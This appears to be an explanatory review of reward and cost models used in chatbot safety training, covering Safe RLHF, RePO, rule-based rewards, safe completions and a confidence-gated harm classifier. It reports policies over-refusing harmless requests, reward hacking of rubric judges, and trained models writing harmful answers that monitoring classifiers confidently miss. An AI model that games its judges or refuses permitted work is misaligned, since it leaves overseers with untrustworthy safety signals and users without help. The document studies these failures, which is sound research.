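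## Safe RLHF and its cost model for chatbot harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used an early form of repeated auditing for chatbots. It trained a chatbot in three rounds, and in each round people labelled new responses from the current model for harm. The method applied the constrained framework from robotics to language models, replacing the simulator's record of accidents with a learned cost model. This model scores a finished response for harm, whereas a robot's cost critic forecasts harm still to come. Several later methods keep this constrained structure and change one part of it.

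### Two sets of labels

In ordinary RLHF, people judge which of two responses is better overall. Suppose a user asks how to become a serial killer, and one response gives a complete, well-organized answer while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second is less harmful, so a single overall preference can't reflect both facts.

Dai and colleagues first had crowdworkers label each response safe or unsafe, taking its prompt into account. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. The crowdworkers then ranked the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

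*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a large public dataset built with the same procedure. Its crowdworkers agreed on 81.7 per cent of safe/unsafe labels but only 60.9 per cent of harm rankings. People evidently find it easier to say whether a response is harmful than which of two is more harmful.

### The cost model's loss

A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model learned from the harm rankings and the safety labels. Both started as LLaMA-7B, an open language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. A positive cost C means harmful and a negative cost means safe. For a pair in which people ranked response y₁ as more harmful than y₂, the loss is

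−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability, and s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is small when the more harmful response has a clearly higher cost. The other two terms are small when each response's cost has the same sign as its s.

Suppose the cost model assigns a cost of 2 to a harmful response and −1 to a safe one. The loss terms are then about 0.05 for the ranking, 0.13 for the harmful response and 0.31 for the safe one. If the costs were 7 and 4, the ranking term would be the same, because the difference is still 3, but the safe response's term would rise to about 4.0. The safety labels therefore determine where zero lies, and a limit on cost would mean little without them.

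Dai and colleagues also tried using a safety classifier's raw scores as the cost, but the policy's harmlessness improved much less. They say the rankings give the policy a direction in which to improve, and the labels make it possible to balance safety against helpfulness.

### A limit on average cost

Ideally, no response would have a positive cost. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee for every response a policy might write, so they limited the average cost. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. During training, each response earns

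(R − λC) / (1 + λ)

together with a KL penalty. R is the reward model's score, and dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing as λ rises. The Lagrange multiplier λ then changes according to

ln λ(new) = ln λ + αλ × (average cost − limit)

where α is a small learning rate and the average is a moving average of recent costs. Updating the logarithm keeps λ positive.

The second round starts with λ = 0.5, α = 0.04 and a limit of −3. If the average cost is 2, it is 5 above the limit, so ln λ rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.1, and λ becomes about 0.55. In an invented example, a full answer to a dangerous question has a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, and a cautious answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. Without the common divisor, their scores are 2.5 and 2.0 before the update and 2.3 and 2.1 after it. If the average cost stays at 2, the next update raises λ to about 0.62, and the cautious answer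 scores higher. Once the average cost falls below −3, λ starts to fall and helpfulness counts for more again.

This correction depends on the cost model. If the model wrongly gave the full answer a cost of −2 as well, that answer would score higher at every value of λ. The error would also lower the average cost, which would slow or even reverse the rise in λ.

### Results over three rounds

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model with little safety training. People labelled 53.08 per cent of its responses to their evaluation prompts as harmful. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, the figure was 2.45 per cent.

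Human raters also found the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B. Its Elo rating was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of direct comparisons. The policy therefore became safer without becoming less helpful, unlike Qwen3-4B, which lost helpfulness when its reward measured only safety. However, many of the evaluation prompts were chosen to provoke harm, and Dai and colleagues did not report how often the model refused harmless requests.

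Because these results come from human evaluations, errors in the cost model cannot explain the fall in harm. But Dai and colleagues did not report how many of the remaining harmful responses the cost model had rated as safe, or whether any type of harmful response had become more common.

Safe RLHF also trained policies with seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 compare their responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 5, 10 and 100 favoured safety too heavily, and weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness too heavily. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

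In theory, some fixed weight should do as well as the adjustable multiplier. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a fixed reward model, cost model and KL penalty, and assume that some policy can stay strictly below the average-cost limit. They show that the best policy under that limit is then also the best policy for one constant weight λ. Average cost falls as λ rises, so they find the right value by binary search and use it to choose among responses from a frozen model. The adjustable multiplier may have done better because it searched for a good weight automatically, or because changing the weight helps in a training run that stops before reaching the best policy. Testing more fixed weights between 0.5 and 5 might have narrowed the gap.

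### Signs of drift

Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and added the prompts that had worked to the prompt set. In one attack, they asked the first-round model about the ideal murder weapon, and it named suitable weapons while declining to answer. In another, it wrote a Python program that used race to decide whether someone would make a good government official. Crowdworkers labelled the current model's responses to the expanded set, and Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model. Each cost model's accuracy on its own round's test data was as follows.

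| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe labels | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
| Harm rankings | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |

The fall of 11 percentage points in the first row may be a sign of drift. As the policy stopped writing plainly harmful answers, more of its responses may have mixed safe and harmful content, as the murder-weapon refusal did. A cost model trained on such responses reached only 84.54 per cent, so the first-round cost model, which was not trained on them, would probably have done no better.

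These figures don't isolate drift, which is a change in how a fixed judge performs, because each comes from a different cost model and a different test set. To isolate it, Dai and colleagues would have needed to test the first cost model on the labelled responses from later rounds. They would also have needed to keep the prompts the same to separate the effect of training the policy from that of the new prompts. They chose many of the new prompts because those prompts defeated the current model, so the test could have become harder even if training had not changed the policy's answers to the old prompts. They also changed the cost model's training after the first round by adding a small penalty for large scores.

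Disagreement among crowdworkers may also limit the later figures. If two workers agree 81.7 per cent of the time, as in BeaverTails, and their errors are independent and equally common, each is right about 90 per cent of the time. Even a perfect cost model would then match only about 90 per cent of single labels. The first-round figure is higher, which suggests the first set of responses was unusually easy to label. The cost models did not become worse at everything, since their ranking accuracy hardly changed.

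### Very safe answers can offset harmful ones

When a limit applies to the average cost, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. If one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second response is harmful. A limit of −3 would catch this pair but not a pair with costs of −12 and 5, which averages −3.5.

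RePO replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so a safe response adds nothing to the penalty and cannot offset a harmful one. For costs of −10 and 5, the average penalty is 2.5. The weight λ rises as long as any response has a positive cost, up to a fixed maximum, and never falls. Near the end of the RePO paper's training runs, about a third of the responses in each batch still had positive costs under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO.

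The table gives the share of responses that the cost model passed and the share that GPT-4o judged safe.

| Model and training | Passed by cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
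| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO did better than Safe RLHF on both measures and also had a higher average reward. The Alpaca-7B comparison is somewhat unfair because it uses the published first-round Safe RLHF model, which Dai and colleagues trained before their red-teaming and with the looser limit of 0. For the Llama comparison, Peng and colleagues trained both versions themselves.

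The gap between the two columns is not a miss rate, because GPT-4o judged responses to 518 prompts, only 100 of which came from the test set that the cost model scored. Peng and colleagues warn that the cost model may be inaccurate on the other 418. The gap was already about 20 points before training. It grew to 39 points for Alpaca-7B and 31 for Llama under Safe RLHF, but only to 24 and 23 under RePO. If optimizing harder against the cost model were enough to explain the larger gaps, RePO should have had the largest, since its responses passed the cost model most often.

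The shape of the penalty may partly explain this. Safe RLHF still favors lowering a response's cost from −4 to −10, which pushes the policy toward whatever the cost model scores as extremely safe. RePO removes that incentive, but it doesn't penalize a harmful response that the cost model wrongly scores at −4.

### False alarms and a fixed penalty

A cost model can also react to alarming words in a harmless response. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response advises calling a locksmith. Dai and colleagues' cost model rated this response unsafe. It gave the same rating to a refusal that described social engineering (tricking people into giving away information) as "dangerous and unethical".

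Pandit and colleagues report that this was a general pattern. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Those counts imply an accuracy of 58 per cent, far below the 84 to 96 per cent that Dai and colleagues measured. They are also hard to reconcile with the results from Peng and colleagues, whose published copy of the first-round cost model passed 90.6 per cent of the responses from the Safe RLHF model. A cost model that flags nine in ten safe responses would probably pass far fewer.

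A shifted threshold could explain the conflict. Pandit and colleagues report the old cost model's scores on a scale from 0 to 1, but the original scores are unbounded and change from safe to unsafe at 0. The individual examples still suggest some sensitivity to wording, but the false alarm rate is doubtful.

They also argue that the loss itself makes such errors inevitable. Five responses to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the ranking terms could outweigh the labels. In their example, a very safe response has a cost of −0.9, and a slightly less safe one gets a positive cost of about 0.1 despite its safe label. But this calculation counts each label only once. In Dai and colleagues' loss, every comparison adds two label terms, so the labels gain weight as fast as the rankings do. With that weighting, the second response gets a cost of −0.45, which is on the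 safe side.

Pandit and colleagues replaced the cost model with a classifier that was trained only on safe/unsafe labels and outputs a probability of harm. They also replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed weight that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They tested each change alone and both together on JailbreakBench, a public set of prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

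| Cost model | Penalty weight | Safe according to people | Safe according to WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable | 57.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 67.5% | 63.5% |
| New classifier | Adjustable | 71.0% | 68.0% |
| New classifier | Fixed | 91.5% | 93.5% |

Each change helped on its own, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate gains. WildGuard, which was not used in training, gave judgments that closely matched those of the human evaluators. The share of responses that people found both safe and helpful rose from 47.0 to 85.5 per cent, so the policy did not become safer just by giving useless answers.

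The new classifier's success seems to contradict the finding by Dai and colleagues that classifier scores worked less well as the cost. But the two classifiers differed in more than their loss. The newer one started from a chat model that already had safety training, and its 2,500 training examples included jailbreak attempts modelled on those in JailbreakBench. Better data may therefore matter more than whether the loss includes rankings.

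"Certifiable" refers to a theorem about the fixed weight, λ. If λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward, the best policy has an average cost of at most the limit plus ε. If rewards range from 0 to 10, the weight of 20 that Pandit and colleagues used would allow the average cost to exceed the limit by up to 0.5. With a limit of 0.5, the theorem would guarantee only that the average cost is at most 1, which is already the highest cost their classifier can give. A weight of 100 would reduce the allowed excess to 0.1, but in their tests even a weight of 30 made many responses much less helpful. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy.

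The fixed penalty still applies to the average cost, so it does not prevent safety compensation. With a limit of 0.5, half of the responses could have a cost of 1 if the other half had a cost of 0. Pandit and colleagues chose the average because they expected a limit on every response to make training brittle. RePO's results suggest that penalizing individual responses can work, at least for models of this size.

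### High confidence in the learned cost

Safe RLHF estimates the average cost from a sample, so a policy can seem to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They train against a stricter limit than the one they need, then test the finished policy on prompts held back from training. The test calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

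upper bound = sample average + t × (standard deviation / √m)

where m is the number of test responses and t depends on the permitted chance of error. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns no model.

Suppose the limit is 0 and the permitted chance of error is 10 per cent, which makes t about 1.3. The test responses have an average cost of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 8. The policy passes with 4,000 responses, because the upper bound is about −0.14, but fails with 100, because the bound rises to about 0.73.

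In 30 trials with a small model and a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent, HC-RLHF never returned a policy whose average cost exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 successes in a row would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained a larger model once at each of five cost limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while ordinary Safe RLHF missed the limits of −9 and −12.

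These tests used the learned cost as the measure of harm. The true average harm can be written as

average true harm = average learned cost + average error of the cost model

A larger test sample makes the estimate of the first term more precise but gives no information about the second. If the cost model gives harmful role-play a cost of −4, testing thousands more role-play responses will only produce a more precise estimate of a low average cost. RePO and Certifiable Safe RLHF have the same limitation, because their penalties also use the learned cost. Over-optimization during training can increase the second term.

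HC-RLHF's cost model has a further weakness because Chittepu and colleagues trained it only on harm rankings, without the safe/unsafe terms. Adding 5 to every cost would leave that loss unchanged, so the rankings don't set zero as the boundary between safe and harmful. A guarantee that the average cost is below zero therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed level of harm. Lower costs should still tend to mean safer responses. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response as more harmless on 46 of 100 test prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties.

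The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, an assumption that may fail once people look for ways around the safety training. Where it holds, developers could bound the rate of harmful responses more directly by having people label the held-back responses. If people correctly labelled a random sample of 300 and found none harmful, the developers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of responses to such prompts are harmful, regardless of the cost model's errors.

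## OpenAI's rule-based rewards for refusing and complying

A cost model like the one in Safe RLHF gives a single number for harm, so when that number is wrong, developers can't easily tell which feature of the response caused the error. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) split the verdict into yes-or-no questions and computed a reward from the answers.

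The OpenAI researchers wanted safety rules they could change without collecting new human labels. In one experiment, some annotators preferred responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Fixing such a problem often requires relabelling the data.

### From a policy to yes-or-no questions

The researchers started from a written policy that assigns one of three response types to each kind of request. In a hard refusal, for example to a request for malware, the model briefly apologizes and says it can't help. In a soft refusal, which is for people who talk about harming themselves, the model acknowledges their feelings and gently encourages them to seek help, but does not describe methods. The model should comply with all other requests, including borderline ones such as classifying a hateful text.

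They then wrote 21 propositions about a response, such as "contains judgmental language" or "contains a short apology". A language model called the grader receives the conversation, one proposition, and a few worked examples. The probability that it answers "yes" is the score for that proposition. The researchers used a grader trained only to be helpful because it labelled disallowed content more precisely.

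Rules for each response type combine the propositions into five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical and disallowed. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities of its propositions, rescaled so that the five add up to 1. The total reward is

R = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is the probability of a proposition or a class, and each w is a weight. The reward model scores only helpfulness, so the other terms must provide the safety part of the reward.

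### One refusal through the calculation

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the response refuses but calls the request reprehensible. To keep the sums short, take only three propositions and three classes, with invented probabilities. The grader gives "refuses" 0.95, "judgmental" 0.80 and "disallowed content" 0.02. The products are

ideal: 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.98 = 0.186

unacceptable: 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784

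disallowed: 0.02

After rescaling, the values are 0.188 for ideal, 0.792 for unacceptable and 0.020 for disallowed. In one variant, Mu and colleagues set the weights for these classes by hand, at 1, −1/3 and −1. With those weights, the response scores 0.188 − 0.264 − 0.020, or about −0.10. The table compares this response with a polite refusal and with one that gives actual instructions, again using invented reward-model scores.

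| Response | Reward model | Rule-based score | Total | Total with weights tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.39 | 3.2 |
| Judgmental refusal | 1.0 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.7 |
| Instructions | 2.0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.0 |

With the original weights, the instructions still beat the judgmental refusal, because the reward model likes them so much. Tripling the weights puts all three in the right order. The right size for the weights therefore depends on the reward model, which is why the main method fits them. For each pair of responses to a prompt, the fitting procedure minimizes

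max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. The pairs came from about 6,700 prompts, each with four responses that a language model had written to order. For a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with the disallowed content. There are so few weights that a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes.

### How accurate the grader was

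The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and tested graders of four sizes. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the others were trained with roughly 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001 per cent as much compute. The last column shows how often the total reward ranked a flawed response to a harmless request above the ideal one.

| Grader | Average accuracy | "Disallowed content" | "Unable to comply" | "Content beyond a refusal" | Ranking errors, harmless requests |
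|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 44% | 7% | 6% | 92% | 33% |
| Small | 68% | 93% | 94% | 8% | 17% |
| Medium | 75% | 93% | 29% | 10% | 5% |
| Large | 94% | 97% | 98% | 89% | 1.5% |

The results behind the averages vary widely. The medium grader was good at spotting disallowed content but usually wrong about whether a response refused. It still ranked responses fairly well, probably because the fitted weights can reduce the effect of an unreliable proposition, or even reverse the effect of one that is nearly always wrong. The measured ranking errors may also be too low, because the researchers had used their own grader, among other filters, to discard test responses that lacked the intended traits.

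When OpenAI trained policies with graders of different sizes, larger graders led to fewer unnecessary refusals but hardly changed safety. This may be because the smallest grader was much less reliable on requests that should be answered. It led to ranking errors in 33 per cent of comparisons for harmless requests, against 5 per cent for requests that called for a hard refusal.

### Results against human feedback

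The main comparison was between three large policies. One was trained only on helpfulness data, another was also trained on human safety labels, and the third was trained with rule-based rewards. Members of the research team judged responses to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them. Automated judges also checked responses to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

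| Training | Safe, according to people | Harmless requests not refused, according to people | WildChat: safe according to the grader | WildChat: safe according to Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 85.7% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 95.2% |

Mu and colleagues summarize the human judgments with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the first two columns. The score was 97.1 for rule-based rewards, 91.7 for human labels and 95.8 for helpfulness alone. It weights unnecessary refusals and harmful answers equally. A developer who cared more about harm might choose the model trained on human labels, because the rule-based model gave about four times as many unsafe answers on WildChat according to Llama Guard 2, and about 20 times as many according to the grader.

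The last two columns also offer a rough check for exploitation of the grader, since Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, played no part in training. The grader was much stricter than Llama Guard 2 on the helpfulness-only model but slightly more lenient on the rule-based model. This reversal is little evidence that the policy learned to exploit the grader, because it also appears in the model trained on human labels, which never trained against the grader.

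In further tests on a medium-sized policy, 96.2 per cent of responses were safe with hand-set weights, compared with 94.5 per cent with fitted weights. But only 2.9 per cent of hard refusals had the ideal style with hand-set weights, compared with 76.7 per cent with fitted weights. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raised safety to 98.6 per cent and increased unnecessary refusals from about 10 to 12 per cent. Adding the rules to the overcautious reward model trained on human labels cut unnecessary refusals from about 25 to 8 per cent, while safety fell by 3 percentage points.

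### What separate questions make easier

Because the propositions are separate, developers can find which question the grader gets wrong, rewrite the grader's instructions and test it again on the labelled set. The change then applies to every later response. Errors in human preference data can stay hidden until training has finished. Mu and colleagues found this when their first policy trained on human labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the examples for harmless requests had included a refusal ranked as bad, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The safety data made up 1 per cent of the reward model's training set. The researchers added more bad refusals and trained again, and the table shows the corrected model.

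The grader is still a learned judge, and a policy can exploit it one question at a time. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this on medical and scientific questions, where each prompt had its own list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and did not rise.

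About a third of the errors came from criteria with two or more requirements, where the judge gave credit for meeting only some. OpenAI's propositions mostly cover one thing each, which should reduce this kind of error. Other errors were more general, such as accepting a response that was on the right topic but never made the required claim. The kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, so a stronger judge seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds.

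A list of questions can also be incomplete. In the medical run with the stronger judge, models that graded with the criteria preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts, while the same models without the criteria preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. About 90 per cent of the criteria's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and the trained policy wrote longer answers with more false claims. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes individual criteria harder to exploit by hiding a random subset, ideally 30 to 50 per cent, at each training step, but this doesn't add missing criteria.

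### Why a one-sided judge produces refusals

OpenAI's model that always refused scored perfectly on safety. In the run described at the start, Qwen3-4B also learned to refuse nearly everything when its reward measured only safety.

Suppose a response earns 1 if the judge passes it and 0 if not, and the judge flags an answer with probability f. A refusal always earns 1, and an answer earns 1 − f on average. Refusing is therefore at least as good for every request, and strictly better wherever the judge has any chance of a false alarm. If a useful answer earns a bonus b, answering pays whenever

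b > f

A bonus of 0.3 is enough to make the policy answer harmless requests that the judge rarely flags. It also rewards a harmful answer on average if the judge flags it less than 30 per cent of the time, provided the helpfulness score doesn't account for harm.

Standard capability tests would hardly have revealed Qwen3-4B's refusals, because their prompts contain nothing to refuse. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the refusing model's scores as 19.5 per cent on a mathematics competition, up from 19.1, and 42.0 per cent on graduate-level science questions, up from 41.7. The training prompts were all harmful, so the policy never received a harmless request that it would plainly have been wrong to refuse.

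A one-sided reward has this effect even when it comes from a fixed rule. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about images with a scoring rule that strongly favoured refusal. A larger model acting as the reference judge classed 42.6 per cent of the smallest model's responses as reward hacking. The share fell to 18.3 per cent for a model 16 times as large, but the judge still rated more than half of that model's responses worse than its responses before reinforcement learning. Adding a check against reference answers helped more than increasing model size, and reduced the share rated worse to 26.4 per cent.

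Some newer rewards score safety and compliance separately. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), which follows the style of OpenAI's rules, gives up to 1.5 points for a safe response to a harmful prompt. For a sensitive prompt, it gives 0.5 points for safety and 1.0 for compliance. The same Qwen classifier judges both, so one error in interpreting a response could affect both parts of the reward.

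### Safe completions

Rule-based rewards still require developers to decide, from the request, whether the model should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of where this fails. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused when the same question began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen", which changed the apparent intent but not the information requested.

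Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response. One model grades its safety s from 0 to 1, with partial marks for minor violations, and another grades its helpfulness h on the same scale. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, for example by clearly explaining why the model won't help and what it can offer instead. Suppose the possible responses to a dangerous request, graded for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), are a full answer (h = 1, s = 0), a bare refusal (h = 0.1, s = 1) and a refusal with useful alternatives (h = 0.6, s = 1). Multiplying the two grades gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so a response with a safety grade of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is. Adding them would give the full answer 1.0, nearly as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

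The product offers no protection when the safety grade is wrong. If the grader gives the full answer s = 1, it earns 1.0, more than either refusal. Too lenient a grade for a minor violation would also be enough, since at s = 0.7 the full answer earns 0.7 and beats the refusal with alternatives. Occasional random misses matter less, because an answer that gets past the grader one time in ten earns only 0.1 on average.

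Yuan and colleagues compared this reward with refusal training in two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The reward made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same on other prompts. On malicious prompts, safe responses scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Much of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2.

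The human evaluation is stronger evidence, because the reviewers were not shown OpenAI's policy and did not supply the training reward. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90 per cent of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent. The share of responses they rated clearly unsafe fell by a third.

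GPT-5's unsafe responses also tended to be less serious than o3's. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, but the matched pair showed a similar shift, so the reward probably explains part of the difference.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card presents safe completions as the replacement for hard refusals. OpenAI's later reports still include measures that don't penalize unnecessary refusals. The main measure for disallowed content in the GPT-5.6 system card checks only whether the output broke the rules, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. In September 2026, OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reported that the model gave safer responses to unsafe requests and made fewer unnecessary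 refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Competing rewards

Another approach changes how the model reasons before it answers. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that a model which shies away from every harmful interpretation of a prompt can't tell an alarming but innocent request from a dangerous one. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters, SEAR, to explore the harmful interpretation in its reasoning and then give a safe answer. On harmful prompts, the rewards are

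reasoning: min(harm score, 0.3)

answer: 1 − harm score

A moderation classifier produces both harm scores. The cap removes the reward for raising the reasoning's harm score above 0.3. Half of the training prompts were harmless, to keep the model from refusing everything. On those prompts, a reward model scored helpfulness and GPT-5-mini checked for refusals.

At first, Kim and Kumar added the two rewards and applied the sum to the whole response. The answers soon became about as safe as they could get, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. They then calculated separate GRPO advantages for the reasoning and the answer, so that each part was trained only on its own reward. This kept the answers safe without the runaway growth in harmful reasoning.

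To compare models, they combined resistance to two automated attacks, s, with compliance on three sets of harmless but alarming prompts, c:

√((s² + c²) / 2)

SEAR scored 0.930. The same starting model scored 0.892 when trained only on the safety of its answers and 0.910 when trained on the summed rewards. An earlier model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909. The scoring formula is lenient towards one-sided models. A model that refused everything and resisted every attack would score 0.71, whereas it would score zero under the harmonic mean that Mu and colleagues used. Each of the three small models was an average of four training runs, which makes it hard to tell how much of a 0.02 difference is chance.

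Kim and Kumar also replaced the start of each model's reasoning with harmful text from another model. On one set of harmful prompts, SEAR's answers then had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model trained only on answer safety and 0.610 for Qwen3-1.7B, which had neither kind of training. The same moderation classifier supplied the training reward and scored this test, so the gap between SEAR and Qwen3-1.7B may partly reflect harmful answers that SEAR had learned to write in ways the classifier doesn't detect.

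## A commercial harm classifier tested as the reward

Lee and colleagues looked for harmful answers that the classifier used in training misses. SEAR may also have learned to write such answers. They trained two chat models against one harm classifier, used other judges to estimate how much harm the classifier missed, and then had people check a sample.

The classifier was Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) describes a service that takes a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data. Lee and colleagues asked Jev whether a response meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property or society, and used its probability of "true" as p. The judge calls for a full training run cost about $2.

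### The confidence gate

Jev's confidence in a yes-or-no verdict is the larger of p and 1 − p, so it is 98 per cent confident whether p is 0.98 or 0.02. A confidence gate accepts every verdict at or above a threshold τ and sends the rest to a slower, stronger judge, here called the delegate. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested such a gate outside training, on choosing the better of two responses. The gate sent 31 per cent of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. Jev and GPT-6 together were 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41 per cent of the cost. Jev's confidence predicted its errors less well when the style of the two answers favoured the wrong one.

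The delegate never receives a harmful response that Jev passes with high confidence. Lee and colleagues call such a response a confident miss. At their threshold of 0.93, it is a harmful response with p below 0.07. A policy trained against Jev might learn to write more of them, so the researchers propose four stages of checks:

1. Before training, fix the wording of the question and the threshold.
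2. Test the judge on responses that people have already labelled, to find the direction of its confident errors.
3. Train the policy while two reference judges measure the confident misses.
4. Have people label a sample of responses from the end of training.

The researchers set only the threshold rule before the study. They based the other criteria on the study's results, so those criteria have not yet been tested on new data.

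The rule picks the lowest threshold at which confident verdicts are at least 95 per cent accurate on 100 labelled responses, which is a small sample. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, Li (2026) set thresholds for Jev and a similar model to miss 5 per cent of positive cases. With 100 to 200 such cases per task, one random split in 20 produced a miss rate above 10 to 17 per cent on the other half of the data.

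### Why a calibrated judge still missed harm

The second stage used WildGuardTest, a public set of chatbot responses with human labels. Of the 1,609 responses, 267 were harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of these, or 11.2 per cent, and confidently flagged none of the harmless ones. All of its confident errors would therefore reward harmful responses in training.

Jev was also well calibrated on this set. Its expected calibration error was 0.014, meaning that when the researchers grouped responses by Jev's stated probability, the stated and actual rates differed by 1.4 percentage points on average. The 30 misses are compatible with that figure. They were 2.3 per cent of the about 1,300 verdicts that passed the gate, and a perfectly calibrated judge with confidences between 93 and 100 per cent could be wrong up to 7 per cent of the time. The misses are a much larger fraction of the harmful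 responses because only one response in six was harmful.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) points out that calibration also depends on the data. *Beyond Ranking* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities did not match human judgements of which search results were relevant. *Escalate or Close* (2026) cites work on security decisions which found that, even on a single dataset, a model can have a low average error and still confidently label a group of attacks safe. Training could make such attacks more common.

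Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have cut the confident misses from 30 to 5, but the gate would have sent 63 per cent of all responses to the delegate.

### Other judges miss the same responses

Replacing Jev with another classifier would not have helped much. Lee and colleagues set the gates of two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, to delegate as often as Jev's. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 29 of the 267 harmful responses and WildGuard 33, compared with 30 for Jev. Jev also missed 15 of the responses that Llama Guard 3 missed and 16 of those that WildGuard missed. If the errors of Jev and Llama Guard 3 were independent, the expected overlap would be about 3 responses (30 × 29/267).

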